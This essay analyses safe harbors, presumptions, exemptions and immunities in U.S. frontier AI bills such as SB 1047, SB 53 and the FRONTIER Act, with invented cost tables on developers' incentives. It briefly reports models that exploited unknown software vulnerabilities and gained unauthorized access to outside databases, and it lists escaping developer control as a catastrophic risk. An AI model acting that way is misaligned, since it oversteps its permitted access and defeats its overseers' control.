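# Safe harbors and compliance defenses against penalties for creating AI risk

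## Penalties before harm, and the kinds of defense against them

A safe harbor is a legal rule that protects anyone who meets its stated conditions from penalties or liability, even if the same conduct would violate a broader standard. U.S. lawmakers have been writing safe harbors, and several weaker protections, into bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Statutes usually identify these models by the amount of computing used to train them. The bills target catastrophic risk. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is still before Congress, the term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The routes it lists include helping someone build a biological weapon and escaping the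 developer's control.

Some proposals would let the state punish a developer for running such a risk even if no harm results. California's SB 1047 went furthest. It would have prohibited the release or use of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the narrower bill that followed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states, with the heaviest approaches failing and the moderate ones passing. The moderate laws do not prohibit unreasonable risk itself. California's SB 53, for example, penalizes a large developer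 that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or departs from its own published framework, whether or not anyone is harmed.

### Paying for harm and paying for risk

Damages are money that a court orders a defendant to pay to the people it has injured. The claimant must show an injury, that the defendant's conduct caused it, and in most cases that the defendant was at fault. According to an essay in Noema, AI developers currently pay only if they skipped well-established precautions and the plaintiffs prove that those precautions would have prevented the injury. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects tort law to govern frontier development for as long as there is little regulation that applies before harm occurs.

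Legislators could drop the requirement of fault, but developers would still be liable only after harm occurs. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would declare frontier development an abnormally dangerous activity and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, however careful they were. It would also rule out the defense that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

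A developer owes a civil penalty to the state for breaking a legal duty. The spring 2024 draft of SB 1047 capped the penalty at 10 percent of the nonlabor cost of training the model, and at 30 percent for later violations. SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act also caps penalties at $1 million per violation but counts each day of a continuing violation separately.

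One feature of catastrophic risk that has pushed lawmakers towards penalties is the size of the possible loss. Weil (2024) points out in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* that an award large enough to compensate the victims of a catastrophe could bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. If a company with $20 billion in combined assets and insurance causes $200 billion in harm, it pays at most a tenth of the damages, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to worry about the other $180 billion. A penalty for creating the risk can be applied before the harm occurs, while the company is still solvent.

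The other feature is timing. The International AI Safety Report, which the California committee quotes, warns that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make mitigation impossible, while acting early on thin evidence could produce ineffective or unnecessary measures. Newsom's veto message raised both concerns, saying that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting but should not regulate without an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. More evidence has emerged since then. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists among the documented problems models that found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and models that gained unauthorized access to outside databases. These cases answer the objection that the risks are merely hypothetical, but a court could not determine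 from them which precautions would have been enough in a given case.

In a damages suit, the parties know what went wrong and argue about why. In a suit over risk alone, the judge has to assess a probability that perhaps nobody has measured, and could penalize a developer that made a sensible judgment under uncertainty. This is the respectable case for giving developers some kind of defense. But Weil argues that because no one yet knows how to make AI systems safe, a developer that can escape liability by adopting the known precautions has little reason to look for better ones. He would therefore add strict liability for actual harm to the penalties.

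### One case under seven kinds of protection

A hypothetical case shows how much the outcome of a lawsuit can depend on the form of the defense. Suppose that a state prohibits developers from releasing a frontier model that creates an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million. One developer has published a safety protocol that describes how it tests for and limits such risks. The protocol lists three checks for biological misuse: a written test of the model's knowledge, four weeks of probing by virologists, and a trial in which untrained volunteers try to plan laboratory work with the model's help. The developer completes the written test, gives the virologists only one week, skips the volunteer trial, and releases the model. Nobody is harmed, but five months later an employee reports the incomplete testing. The attorney general sues for the penalty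 and for an order withdrawing the model until the developer finishes the tests.

Without any special protection for the developer, the attorney general has to prove that the release more likely than not created an unreasonable risk. This is hard because incomplete testing does not make a model dangerous, and the defendant holds the evidence on whether it is. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), on product liability, is based on the premise that developers have functionally exclusive access to the design choices, training data and evaluation results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. The skipped trial makes proof harder still, because it would have produced the best evidence in the case. Under a law like SB 53, the attorney general would have an easier case, since departing from the protocol would be the violation.

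The mildest protection is *a smaller penalty for good conduct*. The attorney general proves the violation as before, and the developer then offers evidence in its favor, such as the completed written test or its cooperation with investigators. SB 53 leaves room for this because the amount of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The judge might settle on $200,000, but the finding of a violation and the request to withdraw the model still stand. Enforcers can also be lenient without any instruction from the legislature, though a developer cannot insist on it. The Progressive Policy Institute (2025) describes state investigators who ask whether a developer exercised due care and who may let it correct the model if it was not at fault.

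The next kind of defense is *evidence of compliance that a court may weigh*. If a recognized industry standard calls for a written test and some expert probing, and the developer did both, the judge may consider this and may find it persuasive. The burden of proof does not change, however, and the attorney general can still argue that the standard is lax or that the whole industry tests too little. Courts already do roughly this in negligence cases, where they treat common practice as evidence of reasonable practice but not as the definition of it.

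A *rebuttable presumption* requires the court to draw a conclusion that it could otherwise refuse. If the developer proves a triggering fact, such as an approved auditor's certification of its protocol, the court must presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the attorney general rebuts this. The attorney general already had to prove carelessness, but she can no longer win by asking the judge to infer it from a thin test record. She needs affirmative evidence, perhaps from an expert who has run the missing trial and watched volunteers succeed, and if she has none, the judge can end the case early. How much evidence she needs depends on how the law is drafted. In federal civil cases, the opponent of a presumption ordinarily has to produce only some contrary evidence, but a legislature can require more, up to clear and convincing proof.

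With an *affirmative defense*, the attorney general first proves the violation, and the developer then escapes the penalty if it raises the defense and proves every element of it. If the elements include "tested the model adequately for biological misuse", the skipped trial weakens the developer's own case, and doubt counts against the developer. The FRONTIER Act contains a small provision of this type. It prohibits knowingly false statements in a developer's report on a new model, but excepts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The text does not assign the burden of proof, though courts ordinarily place it on the party that relies on an exception. An affirmative defense ranks above a presumption here because a developer that proves it has won, whereas a presumption can still be rebutted. In practice, a developer may be better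 off with a presumption that is hard to rebut than with a defense that is hard to prove.

Under a *safe harbor*, the developer normally has to show that it met the stated conditions. The attorney general may dispute that, but she may not argue that the conduct was dangerous all the same. If the statute requires a published protocol and a yearly audit, the developer in the example wins, and expert testimony that the model can coach a novice through a dangerous procedure is irrelevant. If the statute requires the developer to complete every check in its protocol, the developer is outside the harbor, but the attorney general must still prove an unreasonable risk to win the case.

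An *exemption from the duty* works earlier still, because the developer never owed the precautions. Early drafts of SB 1047 exempted models for which a developer could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities. Under such an exemption, the developer in the example would certify the model based on the written test and would not have to carry out the other two checks. The attorney general could challenge the certificate only as unreasonable or dishonest. Weil objected to this feature in particular, because a developer that was wrong about its model, but reasonably and in good faith, would not have violated the statute. A statutory definition can have the same effect while attracting less attention. The FRONTIER Act's definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes any risk from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, and a developer facing a charge of biological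 misuse would surely argue that this exclusion applies.

*Immunity from suit* is the strongest form, since it spares the defendant the litigation as well as the judgment. The FRONTIER Act grants it to licensed independent verifiers, the outside bodies that would assess the largest developers' safety measures, but not to the developers. The immunity covers claims for loss when a catastrophic risk materializes. The only exception is for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. As a matter of law, a verifier that acted consistently with its obligations under the section and the applicable rules has not committed willful misconduct. The plaintiff also cannot demand documents until the verifier has had a chance to seek dismissal. If a statute gave the developer in the example an equivalent immunity from the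 state's claims, the attorney general would probably lose before she saw any test results.

### What the protection covers

Each of these forms can apply to penalties, damages, court orders, or some combination, and the word "liability" in a bill's title or in press coverage often doesn't specify which. The Illinois bill SB 3444 concerned lawsuits over large-scale harm. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that a company would have to prove it did not act intentionally or recklessly, and would also have to publish safety and transparency reports. Such a rule would not help the developer in the invented case, which has injured no one, but it could matter a great deal if a customer later used the model to make a weapon. A safe harbor limited to civil penalties, by contrast, prevents the state from collecting them but lets future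 victims keep their claims. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in comments on a federal framework, treats liability for severe harms "with no blanket safe harbor" as the backstop to a developer's other duties.

A court order is the only one of the remedies that removes the danger directly. The $1 million penalty in the example is also small, since the FRONTIER Act classes a developer as "large" only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Counting each day as a separate violation would raise the maximum to about $150 million over five months, but a company might still pay and leave the model on the market. It could not lawfully do so once a court had ordered the model withdrawn.

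The FRONTIER Act lets attorneys general seek injunctions ordering compliance with the bill's duties. It also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close, and at any hearing the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. In most cases, a provisional order lapses within 45 days. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it based on new findings. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day.

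A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, which leaked in October 2026, would make such orders harder to get. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department and would have to consider the harm the order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Anthropic has since said that it will revise the draft's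 language on overriding state law, and suggested that later proposals will address some of the other criticisms. The dispute is about orders to block a model rather than penalties or damages, but this protection could let a developer keep a doubtful model running for longer than a generous safe harbor against fines would.

"Safe harbor" has another meaning in AI policy. Researchers outside the companies use it for a developer's promise not to sue them or close their accounts when they probe its models for faults in good faith. This kind of safe harbor protects the researchers rather than the developer.

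Critics suspect that safe harbors for developers reward paperwork. Elena Gurevich, an attorney whom PPC Land quotes on SB 3444, wrote that the bill would dilute liability into "compliance rituals", and Weil worried that developers would ask "what boxes they have to check" instead of how to make their systems safe. In the invented case, the result would depend on what the statute required. If it promised certainty only to developers that had completed all three checks, this developer might have run the volunteer trial before release. If it required only a published protocol, the developer could have skipped the trial without legal consequences.

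## How a safe harbor changes a developer's incentives

Economists usually treat precaution as a balance between the cost of care and the expected harm. Suppose a developer spends x on care, leaving a probability p(x) of a catastrophe that would cause harm H. The expected harm is p(x)H, and the best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)H. A developer that spends less leaves risks that would cost less to remove than the harm expected from them. Spending more wastes resources, because the last million dollars of testing prevents less than a million dollars of expected harm.

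The developer pays for care, but other people suffer most of the harm, so a company interested only in profit would take few precautions unless the law or its customers gave it a reason to. A civil penalty is one such reason. If the developer spends x on care, and faces a penalty F with probability q(x), its expected cost is x + q(x)F. More care lowers q as well as p, though not necessarily at the same rate. A safe harbor reduces q to zero for any developer that meets its conditions, so the developer will use the harbor whenever meeting them costs less than its best option outside it.

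### Four levels of care and two penalties

The figures in this example are invented and in millions of dollars. A catastrophe would cause $10 billion in harm (10,000 in these units), and the developer can choose among four levels of care.

| Spending on care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total social cost | Chance of a penalty | Developer's cost if the penalty is 200 | Developer's cost if the penalty is 10 |
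|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 100 | 90% | 180 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 70 | 80 | 60% | 130 | 16 |
| 30 | 0.3% | 30 | 60 | 20% | 70 | 32 |
| 60 | 0.1% | 10 | 70 | 2% | 64 | 60.2 |

The best level of care is 30, since going to 60 would cost another 30 and prevent only 20 of expected harm. With a penalty of 200, however, the developer spends too much, choosing 60 because the extra 30 cuts its expected penalty from 40 to 4. With a penalty of 10, it spends nothing and accepts a 90 percent chance of a fine. The courts behave the same way in both cases, so the difference in care comes entirely from the size of the penalty.

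### Why an uncertain standard distorts care

If everyone knew that the law required spending 30 and the state caught every violation, a penalty of 200 would lead the developer to spend exactly the required 30. Spending less would cost it 200, and spending more would gain it nothing. The developer in the example spends 60 because it cannot know in advance how much a court will require.

John Calfee and Richard Craswell analyzed the effects of this kind of uncertainty in three papers. *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) discusses the legal applications. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the U.S. Federal Trade Commission, and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), a journal article, develop the mathematics. Calfee and Craswell identify two opposing effects. Uncertainty weakens the incentive to take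 care because a careless defendant may escape punishment. But it also strengthens that incentive because each extra precaution lowers the chance that a court will find against the defendant, and the prospect of paying nothing can be worth more to the defendant than the harm that the precaution prevents. Even if courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient, defendants may take too much care or too little.

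In the working paper, the right fixed penalty equals the reduction in expected harm from a little more care, divided by the reduction in the chance of a penalty, both measured at the best level of care. In the example, raising spending on care from 10 to 30 lowers expected harm by 40 and the chance of a penalty by 0.4, which gives a penalty of 100. Raising it from 30 to 60 lowers them by 20 and 0.18, which gives about 111. Because the developer has only four levels to choose from, any penalty between 50 and about 167 would lead it to spend 30, so a penalty of 200 is too large for this developer and one of 10 is too small.

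The result changes when the defendant pays for the harm it has caused instead of a fixed sum. Write p′ and q′ for the amounts by which an extra dollar of care lowers the chance of harm and the chance of liability. At the best level of care, the defendant will want to cut back if

(1 − q) × p′H > q′ × pH

and to do more if the inequality runs the other way. The left side is the part of the benefit of care that the defendant ignores because it may escape liability. The right side is the value to the defendant of a better chance of escaping the whole bill. Calfee and Craswell show that too little care is most likely when the best precautions would reduce the risk almost to zero, since the expected bill is then small and there is little to gain by avoiding it. Catastrophic AI risk may well be such a case. A fixed penalty works differently, because it is as large for a developer with a tiny remaining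 risk as for a reckless one. As long as more care makes a penalty less likely, the developer has a reason to add precautions, including some that are not worth their cost.

### Adding a safe harbor

Suppose the law protects any developer that spends at least 30 on specified precautions. Under the penalty of 200, the developer moves to the best level of care because doing so cuts its cost from 64 to 30. Total social cost falls from 70 to 60. If the harbor requires only 10, the developer spends 10 instead. Compared with having no harbor, its cost falls from 64 to 10, but expected harm rises from 10 to 70 and total social cost rises from 70 to 80.

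Under the penalty of 10, the developer uses neither harbor, because ignoring the law costs it only 9. Removing the uncertainty would not change this, because the developer would rather pay 10 than meet a clear requirement to spend 30.

By contrast, both developers would enter a harbor if all it required was completing a checklist that costs 5 and does nothing to reduce the risk.

| Condition of the safe harbor | Used if the penalty is 200? | Used if the penalty is 10? | Total social cost if used |
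|---|---|---|---|
| Care costing 30 | Yes | No | 60 |
| Care costing 10 | Yes | No | 80 |
| Checklist costing 5, no other care | Yes | Yes | 105 |

The checklist is pure compliance theater, and it does the most harm where the law was working best. Under the small penalty, the developer was taking no care anyway, so the checklist only adds 5 of wasted spending. Under the large penalty, the checklist replaces 60 of real precaution and raises the total social cost by 35.

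Developers will qualify for a demanding safe harbor only if the penalty they would otherwise face is substantial. In the example, the harbor that requires spending 30 is worth using only if the penalty is above about 33, while the checklist is worth using if the penalty is above about 5.6. Under SB 53's $1 million maximum, the developer would not pay even for the checklist. A lax harbor can still reduce total social cost if the penalty is modest. With a penalty of 20 and no harbor, the developer would spend nothing and face an expected cost of 18. It would spend 10 to qualify for a harbor that required it, and total social cost would fall from 100 to 80. Whether a harbor's conditions are too lenient therefore depends on what the developer would have done without it.

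A penalty of about 100 would lead to the same level of care without a harbor, but to choose that penalty, lawmakers would have to predict how the chance of losing in court changes with each additional precaution. Nobody can do that for a law that no court has yet applied. A harbor at 30 gives the right result under any penalty above about 33, however erratic the courts are, but only if 30 is the right level of care. Lawmakers who use a harbor therefore have to judge how much care safety requires instead of predicting how courts will rule.

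Developers also have reasons to want this exchange. Baker and Raskolnikov explain in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that uncertainty makes a company worse off if larger departures from the law are more likely to lead to enforcement or bring heavier sanctions. This is why large, well-advised corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and accept less favorable rules in return for clear ones. Under the penalty of 200, the developer in the example would accept any safe harbor that costs it less than 64, so legislators who offer one at 10 could ask for much more in return. Real companies might pay even more for certainty, because the calculation assumes that the developer cares only about average costs. Calfee and Craswell show that in a damages regime, a defendant that dislikes risk has a stronger tendency to take too much care.

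### Rules, standards and the edge of the harbor

Lawyers call a requirement such as "take reasonable care" a standard and one such as "test the model for four weeks with at least ten virologists" a rule. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that the essential difference is when the law's content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules typically cost more to write, but standards cost more to use, because each company has to predict what they will require and a court then has to determine what they required of past conduct. Where companies can find out cheaply how a rule applies to their plans, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is still unknown.

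In Kaplow's analysis, the expense of writing a rule is easier to justify if thousands of people will use it. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, which favors a standard. But courts may take years to rule on what reasonable care requires, and a developer with a model to release next month cannot wait that long. A safe harbor combines the two forms by giving a rule to developers that meet its conditions and leaving everyone else under a standard.

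Omitting a necessary condition from a safe harbor is a more serious drafting error than including an unnecessary one, because it removes the legal pressure to take that precaution. If the harbor omits a test for dangerous cyber capabilities, a developer can skip the test and the attorney general cannot object. If the harbor requires a biological test for a model with no biological capabilities, the developer can pay for the test, or it can stay outside the harbor and argue, with less certainty of success, that its conduct was reasonable. A vague condition, such as "implement an adequate protocol", leaves developers guessing what a court will consider adequate, as they would without the harbor.

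Susan Morse, a law professor at the University of Texas, observes in *The Truth About Safe Harbors* (2025) that safe harbors do not declare any conduct illegal, yet people outside them can suffer as if they did. She blames intermediaries that apply the harbor too rigidly. The University of Texas School of Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025) gives the example of E-Verify, a government database that U.S. employers can use to check whether someone may legally work. An employer that checks it faces no penalty if the worker later turns out to be ineligible. Some employers therefore reject anyone the database does not confirm, including people entitled to work whose names contain a spelling error, because that is cheaper than examining other documents. Insurers or large customers could apply a safe harbor for AI developers just as rigidly. A developer with an unusual but better testing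 method might then have to buy the standard one as well, or drop its own.

In *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (2016), Morse compared safe harbors with their opposite, sure shipwrecks, which specify conduct that always violates the broader standard. The two produce different patterns of behavior, named in the title of a Dalhousie University post on the article, *convergence versus bunching* (2015). Under a safe harbor, people converge on the boundary from both sides. If the government promises not to question lobbyists who spend up to $10 on food and drink for an official, Morse expects them to spend exactly $10, with cautious lobbyists spending more than they otherwise would and extravagant ones less. When the penalty is 200, the developer in the example would spend more than 30 without the harbor, and the harbor lowers its spending to 30. When the penalty is 40, it would spend 10, and the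 same harbor raises its spending to 30.

A sure shipwreck does not lower spending the way a safe harbor can. Suppose the law makes any spending below 30 a violation that is certain to be penalized, and leaves higher levels to the courts. With a penalty of 40, the developer that would have spent 10 moves up to 30, where it joins others that spend just enough to avoid the violation. With a penalty of 200, the developer stays at 60, because spending 30 still carries a 20 percent chance of a fine. A sure shipwreck therefore doesn't reduce excessive caution, but lawmakers can write one if they know which conduct is clearly inadequate. For frontier models, that is much easier to know than which precautions are enough.

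### Effort moves to what the law measures

The example treats care as a single quantity, but a safety team does many kinds of work, and some are far easier to check under a statute than others. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this problem for employment contracts in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). When tasks compete for an employee's limited time or attention and the employer can measure only some of the results, a bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. In their best-known illustration, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not capture. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer may do better with a weak bonus, or none, even if it can measure one of the tasks very well. This assumes the employee will do some useful work without a specific reward.

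Frontier developers also have motives for safety other than the law, such as their reputation and the convictions of their staff. Suppose that a company has 20 safety researchers. Ten run standard tests, and ten look for dangers that aren't on any list. A new safe harbor requires extensive records of the standard tests, and compiling them takes six people. Qualified researchers are scarce, so the company moves six of the ten looking for new dangers to this work. It spends as much on safety as before and has better documentation, but its model may be more dangerous.

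This can spoil even a harbor that requires the right amount of spending. The harbor at 30 works only if the money goes to the precautions that reduce the chance of harm to 0.3 percent. If the developer could meet the same conditions by spending 30 on record-keeping that reduces the chance only to 0.8 percent, total social cost would be 110, which is worse than taking no care. The developer would be equally protected either way and might prefer record-keeping, which is more predictable and less likely to delay a release.

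Statistical targets have a similar weakness. In the 1990s, the U.S. Department of Education promised to treat a college's sports program as nondiscriminatory if the proportion of women among its athletes was close to their proportion among its students. According to the University of Texas School of Law, some colleges improved the ratio by shrinking men's teams, usually in sports with few powerful supporters, such as wrestling and gymnastics. A safe harbor for developers that fix 95 percent of the dangers their testers report would be open to a similar trick, since a company can raise its percentage by hiring less persistent testers.

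Measured work can sometimes make unmeasured work easier. A researcher who has to write down how a model could help someone make a weapon may notice a route that nobody has tested. When the two kinds of work compete, Holmström and Milgrom's argument suggests rewarding the measured work less. A developer that completes the listed tests could receive a reduced penalty or a rebuttable presumption. It would still have a legal reason to look for other dangers, because an attorney general could use the neglected ones against it.

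### What the model leaves out

Lawmakers have to set a safe harbor's conditions with less information than the companies that will use it. In the example, setting the harbor at 10 instead of 30 saves the developer 20 but adds 40 to expected harm. The developer therefore gains by persuading lawmakers that 10 is enough, and they may have no independent way to check that claim.

Developers also differ in their costs and risks, which Calfee and Craswell assume are the same for all defendants. Suppose a second company's model is twice as dangerous, with chances of harm of 2, 1.4, 0.6 and 0.2 percent at the four levels of care. Total social costs are now 200, 150, 90 and 80, and the best level of care is 60. If the regulator cannot tell the models apart, the chances of a penalty are the same as before, and a penalty of 200 would lead both companies to spend 60. With a harbor at 30, both spend 30.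 Society gains 10 on the ordinary model and loses 10 on the dangerous one, so the harbor produces no net gain. Lawmakers could avoid the loss by setting stricter conditions for more dangerous models, but they would then depend on each developer to reveal how dangerous its model is.

Another omission is that victims may sue after a catastrophe. Suppose that the harbor protects the developer only from the civil penalty, and that a court would find it careless in a damages suit as often as in a penalty case. A company that can pay the full 10,000 in damages would then spend 30 on care even if the harbor required only 10, because its expected damages would fall from 42 to 6 and its total cost from 52 to 36. A company that would go bankrupt after paying 2,000 would spend only 10, because the extra care would reduce its expected damages only from 8.4 to 1.2. The lenient harbor is therefore dangerous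 only if the company cannot pay for the damage. As Weil argues, even very large developers could not pay for the largest catastrophes, so fear of lawsuits will not make up for a harbor with weak conditions.

Finally, the best level of care changes over time. If a company's next model is twice as dangerous as its last, the best level rises from 30 to 60, by the same calculation as for the second company, but the harbor stays at 30 until someone amends it. Better safety methods can also make a harbor obsolete. Suppose researchers invent an automated test that finds more dangers than four weeks of probing by virologists, at a tenth of the price. If the statute specifies probing by virologists, developers will keep paying for it and will have no legal reason to add the new test. A court applying a general standard could take both changes into account in its next case.

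Legislators can instead let an agency revise the conditions every year. This keeps the harbor closer to the best level, but each revision costs money, and companies will lobby over it. A developer that starts a long training project also cannot know which conditions will apply when it releases the model. Under the penalty of 200, the harbor at 30 was worth 34 to the developer because it removed all doubt about a fine. The more often the conditions change, the less a developer will be willing to spend in advance to meet them.

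## An exemption for models shown to be safe: the SB 1047 drafts

The early drafts of SB 1047 exempted a model from most of the bill's duties based on its capabilities rather than its developer's spending on precautions, so legislators did not have to decide how much care was enough. They still had to decide how sure a developer must be that a model qualified, when it had to be sure, and what should happen if the developer was wrong.

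### What the developer had to determine

As Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on February 7, 2024, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, roughly ten times as many as the largest existing models had probably used. It also covered models with similar performance. Before training a covered model, a developer had to establish whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant being able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it made any of four harms much easier to cause: mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; $500 million in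 damage from a model's autonomous criminal conduct; or another harm of comparable severity.

The developer also had to allow for "a reasonable margin for safety", but the bill did not specify its size. If a model became hazardous once half of a group of novices could plan an attack with its help, a developer whose model enabled 45 percent of them to do so could hardly deny that it was close to that threshold. The developer also had to allow for later modifications, such as further training, access to new tools or the removal of safeguards. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further on new data, to demonstrate that capability. The bill set no limit on how much further training the developer had to consider.

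Before training, a developer could qualify if the planned model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that already had a positive safety determination, or than a model outside the bill that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities. The California Legislature's April 8 draft also required that the planned model's general capability be no greater than the existing model's, which made it harder to qualify by choosing favorable benchmarks. A company building the most capable model yet could not have qualified this way, so in practice it would have had to adopt the bill's safeguards, train the model and then test it. If the tests ruled out hazardous capabilities, most of the duties would then have ended.

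### The certificate and the duties it removed

The drafts required a developer that made the determination to send a certificate to the Frontier Model Division, an office that the bill would have created in the state's Department of Technology. A certificate sent before training had to explain the basis for the determination, under penalty of perjury. If the developer made the determination after testing a finished model, the certificate also had to describe its methods and results, but the developer could send it up to 30 days after release. The division would have issued guidance, reviewed certificates and advised the attorney general on possible violations. It could not have approved or refused a determination, so the exemption would have depended on the developer's own judgment until someone challenged it in court.

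An exempt developer did not have to protect the model against theft by sophisticated attackers, maintain the ability to shut it down, write and follow a safety protocol, or certify its compliance every year. It did not have to build safeguards against catastrophic misuse before release. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not apply to it either, because the ban covered only models without a determination. An exempt developer still had a few duties, including reporting some safety incidents within 72 hours. In the April drafts, it had to report dangerous autonomous behavior but not the theft of its model.

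The California Legislature's April 16 draft renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption" and changed "shall determine" to "may determine", so a developer could forgo the exemption and accept the duties. It also extended the penalty of perjury to the certificate after testing and to the yearly certificate that a senior officer of each nonexempt developer had to sign.

### Mistakes made in good faith

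The February text had no special rule for a developer that honestly misjudged its model. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis for an April 2 hearing, shows that legislators added one in March. Under that rule, the developer would count as compliant if it reported the error to the division within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had put the ordinary safeguards in place.

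At first this protection covered only the subdivision on making the determination. A developer that had trained a hazardous model without the required security might still have violated the next subdivision, which imposed the safeguards. The April 16 draft appears to have closed this gap. The developer's other duties stayed in force only if its determination was "unreasonable", and the draft added that a determination resulting from a reported good-faith error was not.

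The 30 days ran from the end of training, regardless of when the developer discovered the error. A developer that found a hazardous capability six months after release could not use the clause. The bill also required tests for hazardous capabilities only from developers that had not claimed the exemption before training. Developers that had claimed it therefore had no express duty to look for errors during the month in which the clause offered leniency for reporting them.

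A developer that missed the deadline could still argue that its determination had been reasonable. The bill defined a determination as unreasonable if the developer failed to consider foreseeable risks, or foreseeable weaknesses in its tests, and reached an inaccurate conclusion as a result. A risk or weakness was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, a government body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or a testing organization that those bodies cited had identified it by the time of release. A developer would therefore have kept its exemption if it tested carelessly but reached the right conclusion, or if its model had a danger that nobody had yet identified. But the bill did not require the other developer to have published its finding, so a company could have lost its exemption over a weakness that only a rival knew about.

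If the developer in the earlier example had certified its model on the written test alone, the attorney general would probably have had to show that the model could help someone build a weapon, and that someone had already found written tests inadequate to rule this out. Weil was therefore right when he complained that a reasonable mistake would not violate the statute. The clause would have stopped the use of a dangerous model only if the developer found the problem quickly and chose to report it.

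### From excluding a possibility to reasonable assurance

The California Legislature's June 5 draft replaced the test for the exemption. A developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The draft added that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

Suppose a developer's tests leave a 2 percent chance that its model could help someone build a weapon. Under the old wording, the developer has not excluded the possibility, so it has to argue that "reasonably" allows for a 2 percent chance. Under the new wording, it can argue that 98 percent confidence is a reasonable assurance. Neither version gave a number, and a court might well have demanded more confidence where the harm was mass death. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), treats the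 change as a clarification that brought in a standard familiar from other laws. The bill had used that standard since February for safety protocols, which had to provide reasonable assurance against hazardous capabilities or the harm they could cause.

The June draft also changed the baseline for measuring danger, and this may have mattered more. Under earlier drafts, a capability was hazardous if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without access to any covered model. Once several covered models were on sale, a new one could have failed this test just by being as useful as its competitors. The June draft instead assumed that people already had access to exempt models. Mowshowitz welcomed this because the old comparison could have been absurd. But the new baseline could also have allowed danger to build up in small steps. Each new model could be slightly more useful to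 an attacker than the last exempt one without making an attack significantly easier, and would then become part of the baseline for the next.

### Objections and replies

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called the exemption a catch-22. It argued that a developer has to train a model in order to test it, but could not train it until it had made the determination. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the bill required a developer only to decide whether it could make the determination. The committee expected that most developers could not, and they could then train the model with the safeguards in place. The committee was right about the text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, shows that the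 Chamber repeated its argument in June, after the determination had become optional. The objection has some force against the exemption before training, which was of little use to a company at the frontier.

The Chamber also warned of "potential criminal liability", which in these drafts meant perjury. In California, perjury requires a willful false statement, so an honest mistake about a model would not ordinarily qualify. But the state's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement that the signer does not know to be true as equivalent to one the signer knows to be false, so an officer who swore that a model had no hazardous capabilities would have risked perjury. The certificate before training was safer to sign because it only had to specify the basis for the determination, which an officer could describe accurately even if the conclusion was wrong. After testing, though, the developer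 had to swear that it had complied with the whole section, and many of the section's requirements depended on what was "reasonable". Legislators later dropped the criminal provisions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024).

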